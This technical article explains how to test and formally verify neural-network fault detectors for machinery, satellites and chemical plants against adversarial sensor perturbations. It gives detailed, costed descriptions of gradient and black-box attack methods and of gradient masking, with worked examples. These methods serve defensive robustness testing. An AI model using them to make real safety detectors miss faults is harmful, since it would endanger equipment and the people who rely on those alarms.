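# Verifying that learned fault detectors withstand adversarial input perturbations in safety-critical embedded systems

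## What a learned fault detector does and what it means for it to be robust

A learned fault detector is a trained model, usually a neural network, that takes in a block of recent sensor readings from a machine, vehicle or plant and outputs either "normal" or the name of a fault. Older detectors use rules written by experts or equations for the machine's physics. To build a learned one, engineers record the machine both healthy and failing, label the recordings, and adjust the model's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. The result is a long list of weights that nobody can check by reading. The detector may classify every recording correctly and still misclassify a reading that differs from one of them by less than the sensor's noise. A detector is robust if it makes no such errors within a stated range of changes to its input, and verification is the attempt to prove this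 before the detector goes into service.

Much of the research concerns rotating machinery. *BearingNAS* (Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that worn bearings account for 40 to 50 per cent of failures in rotating equipment, and describes detectors small enough to run inside the vibration sensor. For chemical plants, the usual test case is the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated production line. The version used in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) has 52 sensors and 28 types of fault. In aerospace, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector for reaction wheels, the motor-driven disks that turn a satellite. Nobody can physically inspect these wheels in orbit.

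Some related models output a number instead of a fault name. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace worked on one that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings in airborne equipment. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes its output as an aid to maintenance on the ground. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, study a model that estimates the remaining useful life of a turbine engine and another that estimates the charge left in a lithium-ion battery.

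### From sensor to alarm

An accelerometer on a motor housing converts acceleration into voltage. The accelerometers behind the Case Western Reserve University bearing recordings, a standard benchmark, produce 100 millivolts per g, so an acceleration of 0.5 g gives 50 millivolts. An analogue-to-digital converter samples that voltage at fixed intervals and rounds it to the nearest of a limited set of integer codes. Software then standardises the value by subtracting the channel's mean in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean were 0 and the standard deviation 0.25 g, the 0.5 g reading would become 2.0. Standardisation lets a model take in different quantities, such as pressure and temperature, on a common scale. It also sets the scale for judging whether a change is small. In this example, a change of 0.015 in standardised units is a change of 0.00375 g.

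The reading then joins a window, the block of consecutive readings from all channels that the detector processes at once. Pozdnyakov and colleagues use 32 time steps from 52 sensors, or 1,664 numbers. Their detector maps each window to a list of scores, one for "normal" and one for each fault. It outputs the class with the highest score, and any class other than "normal" raises the alarm. If the window slides forward one step at a time, each reading stays in it for 32 successive outputs, so one bad value can affect all of them.

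A fault detector on an embedded target, meaning a small processor built into the equipment, must work within tight limits. Garavagno and colleagues searched for the best network that would fit each of three chips: two ordinary microcontrollers and a motion sensor with a processor in the same package. They timed all three networks on the sensor chip.

| Chip | Working memory | Storage | Multiplications per window | Time per window | Accuracy |
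|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F030F4P6 | 4 kiB | 16 kiB | 7,700 | 157.6 ms | 85.25% |
| STM32C011F6P6 | 6 kiB | 32 kiB | 70,800 | 504.5 ms | 98.75% |
| LSM6DSO16IS | 8 kiB | 32 kiB | 97,900 | 624.6 ms | 99.50% |

Their window holds 512 samples, taken at 12,000 per second. Stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, those samples alone would fill half the memory of the smallest chip. This is one reason engineers use quantisation, which replaces real-valued numbers with a few discrete values such as 8-bit integers. *Tin-Tin* (2025), which trains small networks directly on microcontrollers and uses bearing faults as one of its cases, reports that quantisation reduces memory load by up to 40 per cent. But quantisation also introduces a rounding error at every step, which a proof about the original network does not automatically cover.

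Processing time is just as limited. The 512 samples span about 43 milliseconds, roughly one and a quarter turns of the motor shaft, but the most accurate network needs 625 milliseconds to process them. In that time, enough new data arrives to fill more than fourteen further windows. This delay hardly matters for a bearing that wears out slowly, but it would matter a good deal where a fault has to trigger a shutdown within a fraction of a second.

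### Missed faults and false alarms

A detector can miss a fault by outputting "normal" for a failing machine, or raise a false alarm by reporting a fault on a healthy one. It can also name the wrong fault, but that still prompts someone to inspect the machine. Accuracy, the share of test windows with the right answer, does not distinguish between these errors.

The 99.50 per cent accuracy in the table does not show how serious the model's errors were. The test set works out at 400 windows, 40 for each of ten classes, only one of which is the healthy state, so the model got two windows wrong. If both errors confused a 0.007-inch flaw with a 0.014-inch flaw in the same part, the operator loses almost nothing. If the model classified two healthy windows as faulty, the false-alarm rate is 2 in 40, or 5 per cent, and a chip that completes a window every 0.62 seconds would raise nearly 7,000 false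 alarms a day. The class proportions also change in service, because machines are healthy most of the time. On a motor that is healthy 99 per cent of the time, a model that always outputs "normal" is 99 per cent accurate but misses every fault.

Longuet and colleagues publish the full breakdown for their satellite detector, which sorts recordings into nominal operation and four anomalies, A to D, each at three levels of urgency. Its overall sensitivity, the share of anomalies that it reports as an anomaly of any kind, is 99.6 per cent. Yet it classifies 6.7 per cent of A1 cases, the mildest form of anomaly A, as nominal. This barely lowers the overall figure because A1 makes up only about one anomaly in fourteen. The detector also raises an alarm on 1.9 per cent of nominal recordings. If only one recording in a thousand came from a failing wheel, 100,000 recordings would contain 100 real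 anomalies and produce about 1,900 false alarms.

Which error is worse depends on the equipment. For the satellite, Longuet and colleagues rank missed faults as worse than false alarms, since a broken wheel can end the mission, while false alarms burden the ground staff. A claim of robustness needs to address the two errors separately, because a detector whose "normal" output is very hard to change may also keep reporting "normal" when there is a fault.

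### Why the worst case matters without an attacker

Sensor values can be wrong for several reasons. Random noise shifts each reading up or down. Drift pushes a whole channel steadily in one direction, as when a sensor ages; Longuet and colleagues model it as a bias that grows linearly with time. A deliberate perturbation is a set of small shifts that someone computes, often from the detector's own weights, to change its answer. Pal and colleagues give both intentional and unintentional noise as reasons to verify.

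A deliberately chosen perturbation can do much more damage than a random one of the same size. Pozdnyakov and colleagues measure the strength of a perturbation by ε, the largest change to any single input value, in standardised units. Their plain fully connected network has an accuracy of 0.89 on clean data. When they shifted every value in the window up or down at random by 0.015, accuracy stayed at 0.89. When they used one step of a simple attack algorithm to choose the direction of each shift, keeping the size at 0.015, accuracy fell to 0.60. Random shifts did equal damage only when they reached a size between 0.09 and 0.12, six to eight times as large.

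Geometry explains most of this. Each window is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each input value, and the detector's decision boundary is a surface in that space. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that if the surface is nearly flat, a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the shortest path to the boundary before it changes the detector's output. For 1,664 input values, that is about 41 times as long. A random direction in so many dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary, so very little of the perturbation moves the window toward it.

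I think the next result undermines the reassuring conclusion one could reasonably draw from this, that without an attacker there is only noise, and noise is mostly harmless.

 Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, run the same geometry backwards. For a linear model, if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at the distance

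d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is 0.23. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy sample lies 5.54 away from the clean input, more than 20 times as far. So even a modest error rate under noise means that a much smaller change would also cause an error. The neural networks they tested came close to this prediction, though they classified photographs and not sensor windows.

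The formula also shows how far away the boundary must be for errors to be rare. A chip that processes a window every 0.62 seconds gives about 138,000 answers a day, so an error rate of one in 100,000 still means more than one wrong answer daily. Reducing a linear detector's error rate from 1 per cent to that level requires moving its boundary from 2.3σ to 4.3σ away. The distance to the nearest error is therefore useful even when nobody is searching for that error.

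Real disturbances are also less random than coin tosses. Drift moves all the readings of a channel together, so it can change the input in only a few directions, some of which may be harmful. Fawzi and colleagues cover an intermediate case, where the perturbation is the worst one within a randomly oriented subspace of m dimensions. The protective factor then falls from √d to √(d/m). If each of 52 channels could drift at its own rate, m would be 52 and the factor would drop from 41 to under 6. This is only a rough estimate, because the theorem assumes a random subspace and the one produced by drift is not random.

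The worst case can also be too strict, because the pattern of 1,664 signs that defeats a detector may never come from an ageing sensor or a loose cable. The choice of which changes the requirement covers therefore matters a great deal.

### Margin, perturbation set and local robustness

Write s(x, j) for the score of class j on the window x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other:

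margin(x) = s(x, y) − max { s(x, j) : j ≠ y }.

The answer is right while the margin is positive. The perturbation set contains every altered input against which the detector must hold. The usual choice lets each value move by at most ε, independently of the others:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }.

The detector is locally robust at x if margin(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε). An adversarial example is any x′ in B(x, ε) for which the detector gives the wrong answer. Longuet and colleagues note that the term for local robustness in the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 is "stability".

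Some definitions in the literature require only that the answer stay the same across the set, so a model that always outputs "normal" meets them. The margin definition requires the correct answer, so such a model fails on every faulty window. It still passes on every healthy window, which is a good reason to report robustness for healthy and faulty windows separately.

For faulty windows, it often makes sense to use a weaker requirement that the highest score among the fault classes stay above the score for "normal". This rules out missed faults but allows the detector to confuse one fault with another. Longuet and colleagues check both the stronger and weaker requirements. For models that output a number, Pal and colleagues require that the whole range of possible outputs stay inside an allowed band.

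### Why attacks and proofs bound robustness from opposite sides

Ideally, we would know the share of test windows on which the detector is both correct and locally robust. Testing cannot establish this share. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that a test checks one input vector, not the whole set. Even testing only the corners of B(x, ε), where every value is at one of its two extremes, would need 2¹⁶⁶⁴ runs for a Tennessee Eastman window, a number with 501 digits. Other methods avoid this enumeration, but deciding local robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

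An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Finding one proves that the detector is not robust at that window, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) concludes that stronger attacks give tighter bounds. The 0.60 that Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured at ε = 0.015 is one such upper bound, and the 0.89 under coin-toss noise is a much looser one.

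A verifier computes a lower bound on a window's margin over the entire perturbation set. If that bound is positive, the detector is locally robust at that window. A sound verifier never proves a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one because its bound is often too low. Certified accuracy, the share of windows classified correctly and proved robust, is therefore a lower bound on the share that are both classified correctly and robust. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict given enough time, but it usually runs out of time.

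Suppose a detector classifies 900 of 1,000 test windows correctly. An attack makes it misclassify 250 of those, and a verifier proves another 480 robust. True robustness at that ε then lies between 48 and 65 per cent, with the other 170 windows undecided. A better attack or a better verifier would narrow the gap. The lower limit deserves more trust than the upper one. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, observes that new attacks adapted to a defence can usually defeat it if its robustness has not been proved, whereas a correct proof holds against every attack within its stated conditions.

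### A toy detector

A detector with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let x₁ be a standardised vibration level and x₂ a standardised temperature, and let

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.

The detector reports "fault" when m is positive. The two ReLU terms together form the score for "fault", and the score for "normal" is a constant 1, so m is the margin when the machine is faulty.

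The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. A microcontroller needs only one comparison to compute ReLU. Garavagno and colleagues use it in every convolutional layer of their bearing networks, and the satellite detector contains two networks with ten ReLU units each.

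At the average reading, x = (0, 0), both terms are zero and m = −1, so the detector reports "normal". With average vibration and an unusual temperature, x = (0, 1.5), the terms are 1.5 and 0, and m = 0.5, a fault. The reading to keep in mind is the faulty one at x = (1, 0.5). There the sum is 1.5 and the difference 0.5, both positive, so

m = 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.

The detector is locally robust at this reading if m stays positive throughout the square centred at (1, 0.5) with sides of length 2ε. Close to the centre, both ReLU inputs are positive, so x₂ cancels out and m = 2x₁ − 1. Where x₂ exceeds x₁, the second ReLU outputs zero and m = x₁ + x₂ − 1. An attack or a proof has to account for both formulas once the square is large enough to contain such points.

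## How adversarial inputs are computed

Searching for an adversarial example takes little computation because it uses the same mathematics as training the detector. The loss J is a number that grows as the correct class's score falls behind the others. During training, software computes how J changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce J. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how J changes with each input value, and adjusts the input to increase J. The rates of change for all the input values form the gradient, ∇J. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the whole gradient, which has 1,664 entries for a Tennessee Eastman window, so the computation an attack needs is usually measured in gradient evaluations.

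*AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) names the four prominent algorithms in current use: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. All four date from 2014 to 2017.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack moves every input value by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

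*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the fast gradient sign method from a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size w, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε·w·n. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. With 1,664 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.015, the score changes by about 2.5.

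For a linear model, this step is the worst possible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of its adversarial examples at the same ε. The method needs only one gradient. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still calls it the most widely used adversarial test in the literature.

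On the toy detector, the attack can lower m directly. At the faulty reading (1, 0.5) the gradient of m is (2, 0), because x₂ cancels out there. With ε = 0.6 the step lowers x₁ by 0.6 and leaves x₂ where it is, which gives (0.4, 0.5). There

m = ReLU(0.9) + ReLU(−0.1) − 1 = −0.1,

and the detector misses the fault.

The gradient had predicted a lower value, 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, but the step crossed the line x₁ = x₂, where the formula for m changes. Such changes also occur in real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced straight lines from clean inputs and found more of them along the fast-gradient direction than along a random one. That contradicts the near-linearity assumption from which Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method. The method often works anyway, but a single step can stop well short of the worst case.

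### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇J(xᵗ, y)) ).

The clip operation sets any value outside xᵢ ± ε to the nearest limit, so the input stays within the perturbation set.

The toy attack continues from (0.4, 0.5). Only the first ReLU is now active, so the gradient of m is (1, 1), and a step of 0.1 in each coordinate leads to (0.3, 0.4). Since x₁ may not fall below 0.4, clipping gives (0.4, 0.4), where m = 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2. No point in the square gives a lower m. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so m is at least 2x₁ − 1, which is at least −0.2 because x₁ ≥ 0.4.

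The starting point of the search also matters. If the search for a false alarm starts at the healthy reading (0, 0), again with ε = 0.6, both ReLU inputs are zero. Standard software sets the slope of ReLU to zero there, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the search never moves. Yet (0.6, 0) is in the square and gives a false alarm, with m = 0.2. Starting from a random point in the square usually solves this. The search still gets stuck if it starts where x₁ is below −|x₂|, because m is flat in that quarter of the square, but from anywhere else it reaches m = 0.2. One random start therefore fails a quarter of the time, and five independent starts all fail about once in a thousand tries.

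In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. Their evidence comes from images of digits and small photographs, and it does not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss. The number of gradients computed per window is the number of steps times the number of restarts, so 40 steps and 10 restarts take 400 gradients.

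### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The two methods so far test whether the detector fails within a fixed ε. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead search for the smallest change that makes it fail. Running either attack on every test window gives a list of distances, from which an engineer can calculate accuracy under that attack at any ε.

DeepFool comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. It pretends that the network is linear around the current point, computes the shortest route to the boundary of that linear model, moves there and repeats. With two classes and a margin m, each move is

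r = −m(x) · ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖².

With more classes, DeepFool makes this calculation for every wrong class and moves toward the nearest boundary. On the toy detector at (1, 0.5), m = 1 and ‖∇m‖² = 4, so r = (−0.5, 0) and the new point is (0.5, 0.5), exactly on the boundary. The length of this step, 0.5, is the true distance to the boundary, found here with a single gradient. DeepFool then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to cross the boundary, reaching (0.49, 0.5), where m = −0.01.

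In experiments on real networks, DeepFool took fewer than three iterations. Each iteration needs one gradient per class, so two iterations on a ten-class bearing detector require 20 gradients. For one handwritten-digit network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with 20 for the fast gradient sign method, and found perturbations one-fifth as large. DeepFool is a greedy method and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

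The attack in Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, spends far more computation. For a chosen wrong class t it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max{ s(x′, j) : j ≠ t } − s(x′, t), −κ ).

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until class t has the highest score, and κ sets how large a lead t must have. To make the detector miss a fault, t is set to "normal". If the constant c is too small, the search stays near the clean input and fails, and if it is too large, the search succeeds with a needlessly large change. Carlini and Wagner therefore try 20 values of c by binary search and run 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 gradients per starting point and target class. Most of these steps are a precaution, since 92 per cent of their runs came within 5 per cent of the best result after 1,000 steps.

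Inputs must also stay within a valid range. Carlini and Wagner write each value as a smooth function of a new variable, x′ᵢ = ½(tanh wᵢ + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w. For a sensor, the range would run from the lowest to the highest reading the converter can output. The converter outputs only whole codes, just as an image file stores only whole pixel values, and rounding can undo a very small perturbation. When rounding undid an attack, Carlini and Wagner restored it by changing one rounded value at a time, which never failed in their attacks.

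They also compared seven versions of f. Cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss and the default J in the one-step attack and PGD, performed worst. The best version produced perturbations about a third as large as those from cross-entropy. An engineer who runs PGD on a fault detector would therefore benefit from also running it with the margin as J.

### Attacks without access to the model

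An outsider, or a company that buys a detector as compiled code and wants to test it, may not have the weights. Both can still feed input windows to the detector and record its outputs.

An attacker can compute adversarial inputs by training a substitute for the target model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that starts with a small set of plausible inputs. The attacker queries the target for their labels and trains the substitute on them. The attacker then adds a copy of each input, shifted slightly in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, queries the target for the new labels, and retrains. Each round doubles the set, so starting with n inputs requires n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Finally, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute and passes the resulting inputs to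 the target.

Their first target was a digit classifier on the servers of MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning as a web service. Starting from 100 hand-drawn digits, they made 6,400 queries over six rounds. The substitute was only 67 per cent accurate, but the target misclassified 78.72 per cent of the adversarial examples computed on the substitute. Starting from 150 images of the benchmark's test set raised the misclassification rate to 84.24 per cent. These figures are for ε = 0.3 on pixels between 0 and 1, which is a large change for sensor data. The number of queries is a smaller obstacle, since even the slowest bearing network in the previous section, at 625 milliseconds per window, would process 6,400 queries in 67 minutes. Papernot and colleagues also show how to reduce this number by doubling the set for only σ rounds and adding a fixed κ queries per round after that, for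 a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 inputs, three doublings and 400 queries in each of three further rounds, the total is 2,000.

The alternative is to search on the target itself. If the target outputs scores, an attacker can estimate a gradient with two queries per input value, one with the value raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly. The slope is the difference between the two scores divided by the distance between the two values. Around (1, 0.5) on the toy detector, m is 1.2 at x₁ = 1.1 and 0.8 at x₁ = 0.9, so the slope in x₁ is 2. At both x₂ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, m is 1, so the slope in x₂ is 0. With 1,664 inputs, each gradient takes 3,328 queries.

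Many detectors output only a class name. In that case, all four of those toy queries return "fault", so the estimate fails. A decision-based attack instead starts from a reading that already gets the wrong answer and moves back toward the original. On the line from the healthy reading (0, 0) to the original (1, 0.5), the toy detector changes its answer at (0.5, 0.25). Ten queries, each halving the interval, locate that point to within a thousandth of the line's length. There, the largest change to either value of the original is 0.5, which is the true minimum in this example. In a window with more than a thousand values, the first crossing is rarely so close, and the attack has to search along the boundary for a nearer one.

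| Attack | Needs | Cost per window |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | weights | 1 gradient |
| PGD, 40 steps and 10 restarts | weights | 400 gradients |
| DeepFool, ten classes, 2 iterations | weights | 20 gradients |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | weights | 200,000 gradients per target class and start |
| Substitute, 100 inputs and 6 rounds | class names | 6,400 queries once, then 1 gradient on the substitute |
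| Estimated gradient, 1,664 inputs | scores | 3,328 queries per gradient |

### Gradient masking

A defence can use gradient masking to make the gradient useless, so that all the gradient attacks fail even though every adversarial example still exists.

Multiplying both of the toy detector's scores by 200 is enough to stop an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. Every decision stays the same, but the margin at (1, 0.5) is now 200, and the usual conversion of scores to probabilities gives "normal" a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero, so the gradient of the loss also becomes zero and the attack stays at (1, 0.5). The detector still misses the fault at (0.4, 0.5), and an attack on the scores themselves finds that point at once, because the margin's gradient has only grown from (2, 0) to (400, 0).

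Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, worked in much the same way. The defence once looked promising, as it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced this effect to very large scores. They scaled the scores down inside the attack, made two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images. Their more computationally intensive attack succeeded on all of them.

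Rounding has a similar effect. If software rounds each toy input to the nearest 0.1 before the detector reads it, the output changes only in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this by rounding normally on the forward pass and treating the rounding step as if it did nothing on the backward pass. For the toy detector, this restores the gradient (2, 0), so the attack works again. Quantised code in embedded detectors rounds at every layer, so a gradient attack without such a correction would find nothing, and the detector would appear perfectly robust.

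Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers adapted their attacks to each of these seven, breaking six completely and the seventh partly. Where a defence added randomness, for instance, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples.

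### What a sound attack test needs

A test should run several algorithms on each window and count the window as broken if any of them succeeds. PGD needs random restarts, and it should also be run with "normal" as the target class on every faulty window. Without that target, an attack that stops at any misclassification will often end at a neighbouring fault class, and the test will understate how many faults the detector can be made to miss.

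The attack also has to cover every part of the system that could block it, including filters, rounding and any second model that checks the first. For example, *CITADEL* (2026) detects radio jamming in industrial wireless networks by combining a classifier with a model that flags unfamiliar signals. Its evaluation includes attacks on each model alone and on both together. Under the strongest attack, the classifier labelled fewer than 2.2 per cent of jammed windows as harmless. When the attack targeted only the second model, the classifier stayed correct on 99.9 per cent.

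Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- one step succeeds more often than many steps;
- an attack without access to the model beats one with access;
- random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger ε does not raise the success rate;
- some inputs survive even when ε has no limit.

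The last check requires a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets, no value of ε was large enough for the fast gradient sign method to cause every input to be misclassified. Inputs that withstand this method may do so only because the method is weak.

### Attacks on fault detectors

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) applied these methods to vibration signals, an application they describe as previously unstudied. They used the Case Western Reserve University bearing recordings, divided into nine fault classes and one healthy class. Each class had 1,000 examples of 2,048 samples, scaled to between 0 and 1. They trained six networks, each with at least 99.43 per cent test accuracy, and attacked them with full access to the weights. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, first when any wrong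 class counted as success and then when the attack had to produce a chosen class.

| Network | One step, any wrong class | PGD, any wrong class | One step, chosen class | PGD, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 97.50 | 99.90 | 15.85 | 29.55 |
| LeNet | 79.95 | 99.95 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| Residual network | 92.25 | 95.20 | 20.30 | 31.25 |
| AlexNet | 65.80 | 96.40 | 12.75 | 96.50 |
| CNN1d | 85.55 | 94.25 | 19.45 | 0 |
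| BiLSTM | 81.45 | 92.15 | 1.35 | 5.45 |

PGD's stronger results in the second column reflect both a better algorithm and a larger perturbation. Chen and Yan report the logarithm of signal energy over noise energy. By that measure, the one-step noise had between 1 and 3 per cent of the signal's energy, and the PGD noise had between 13 and 25 per cent. If they computed the energy on the scaled recordings, much of the signal's energy came from a constant offset, so the noise was larger relative to the vibration itself than these percentages indicate.

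Most of the wrong answers behind these high success rates fell into four classes, all of them faults, so most of them were not missed faults. Chen and Yan remark that turning a faulty signal into a healthy one is hard, while turning one fault into another is easy. These detectors might therefore do far better than the table suggests under the weaker requirement from the previous section, which only rules out missed faults, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

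Their proposed defence is less convincing. They concluded that normalisation protects a detector because AlexNet, the only network that failed badly against targeted PGD, was also the only one of the six that didn't normalise its data internally. Adding normalisation to AlexNet lowered the success of the same attacks. But the five normalised networks still failed on more than 92 per cent of windows when PGD could aim for any wrong class. CNN1d also shows the first of the five warning signs: a single-step attack reached the chosen class in 19.45 per cent of cases, while PGD, with about five times the noise energy, never did. Masked gradients would explain this result just as well as robustness, and distinguishing the two requires an attack adapted to the normalisation layer.

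Later work drops some of this experiment's assumptions. Industrial training data are often scarce and poor, so both the detector and an attacker's substitute model may have badly placed decision boundaries. An ordinary attack can fail on such a network because pushing a misclassified window away from its current label may push it into the correct class. *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* (2024) presents an attack for this situation. The attack scores how far the network's classifications can be trusted, uses that score and the predicted probabilities to rank the wrong classes, and then runs a gradient attack toward one target after another. The paper reports better results than existing attacks on one benchmark and one industrial case.

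Other studies assume the attacker has no access to the model's weights. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* criticises earlier research on rotating machinery for unrealistic assumptions about what the attacker knows, and alters the signal's frequency content instead. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) tests intrusion detectors for the data bus inside vehicles. It computes one-step and PGD attacks on a substitute neural network, limits the change to 1 or 5 units per byte, applies the altered inputs to simpler models, and counts false alarms and misses separately. Fault detection studies would benefit from separate counts too. The thesis *Adversarial robustness of deep learning enabled industry 4.0 prognostics* examines models that output a number. It applies one-step and iterative attacks to five kinds of remaining-useful-life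 estimator, on turbofan and battery data, and finds that both could seriously distort the predictions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks and simulators, and one study gives direct reason to doubt that the results carry over to real plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 anomaly detectors against seven disturbances designed around what an attacker could do, with each detector limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On a simulated chemical process, at the second of four severity levels, the classical detectors caught every instance of six disturbances, while the neural detectors reached a detection rate of 0.89 or better on only two. On data from a real sodium test facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and disturbance, and the neural detectors came last. The two processes share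 no equipment, so the gap is not purely due to the difference between simulation and reality, but it is still a good reason not to quote a simulator detection rate as the rate to expect on a plant.

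## Which disturbances can reach a sensor signal

Most of the attacks described so far can change each value in a window independently by up to ε, but few real disturbances do this. A badly calibrated thermometer adds the same error to every reading, and a loose cable affects only one channel. An engineer has to decide which altered inputs the detector must withstand before testing or proving anything, because the same detector can be robust to one set of inputs and fail on another, even with the same ε.

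### Kinds of perturbation set

δ(t, c) is the change to the reading at time step t in channel c. The usual set of disturbances requires only that |δ(t, c)| ≤ ε for every t and c, and narrower sets add conditions. If only channel k can be wrong, δ(t, c) is zero in all the other channels. If the error in channel k is a calibration error, δ(t, k) is also the same at every time step, so a single number describes the whole disturbance. The table shows how many numbers are needed to describe a disturbance in each set, for a Tennessee Eastman window of 32 time steps and 52 channels.

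| Perturbation set | Possible cause | Free numbers | Proofs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value in every channel | someone edits the stored data | 1,664 | 1 |
| Every value in one channel | noise or tampering at one sensor | 32 | 52 |
| Every channel at one instant | a voltage spike | 52 | 32 |
| One value | one corrupted sample | 1 | 1,664 |
| Constant offset in every channel | calibration errors | 52 | 1 |
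| Constant offset in one channel | one badly calibrated sensor | 1 | 52 |

The last column is included because nobody knows in advance which sensor will go wrong. An engineer who assumes a single bad channel has to prove robustness for each of the 52, although each proof covers far fewer inputs. Nobody knows in advance when the fault will occur either. Pal and colleagues, in verifying a battery model, consider noise on one or several channels, at one time step or all of them. Their narrowest pattern alters only the last of 30 time steps in one channel. If the window slides forward one step at a time, this covers the output when a bad reading arrives, but not the next 29 outputs, when the reading is still in the window at earlier positions.

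The number of free values is a poor guide to the danger, as the toy detector shows. At the faulty reading (1, 0.5), with ε = 0.6, a temperature error alone cannot hide the fault, because m is never below 2x₁ − 1, and that stays at 1 as long as the vibration value is right. A vibration error alone can hide it, as the one-step attack did by lowering x₁ to 0.4. Now suppose that both sensors share a power supply, and a fault in the supply shifts both readings by the same amount. A shift of −0.6 leads to (0.4, −0.1), where

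m = 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.2.

This is the same minimum that PGD found, yet the shared fault has only one free number.

A proof of robustness over the widest set of disturbances also covers every narrower set inside it. If an attack succeeds inside a narrow set, the detector is also not robust over any wider set that contains it. But an adversarial example from the widest set may lie outside all the narrower ones, and then it is little evidence that calibration errors or loose cables would cause the detector to fail.

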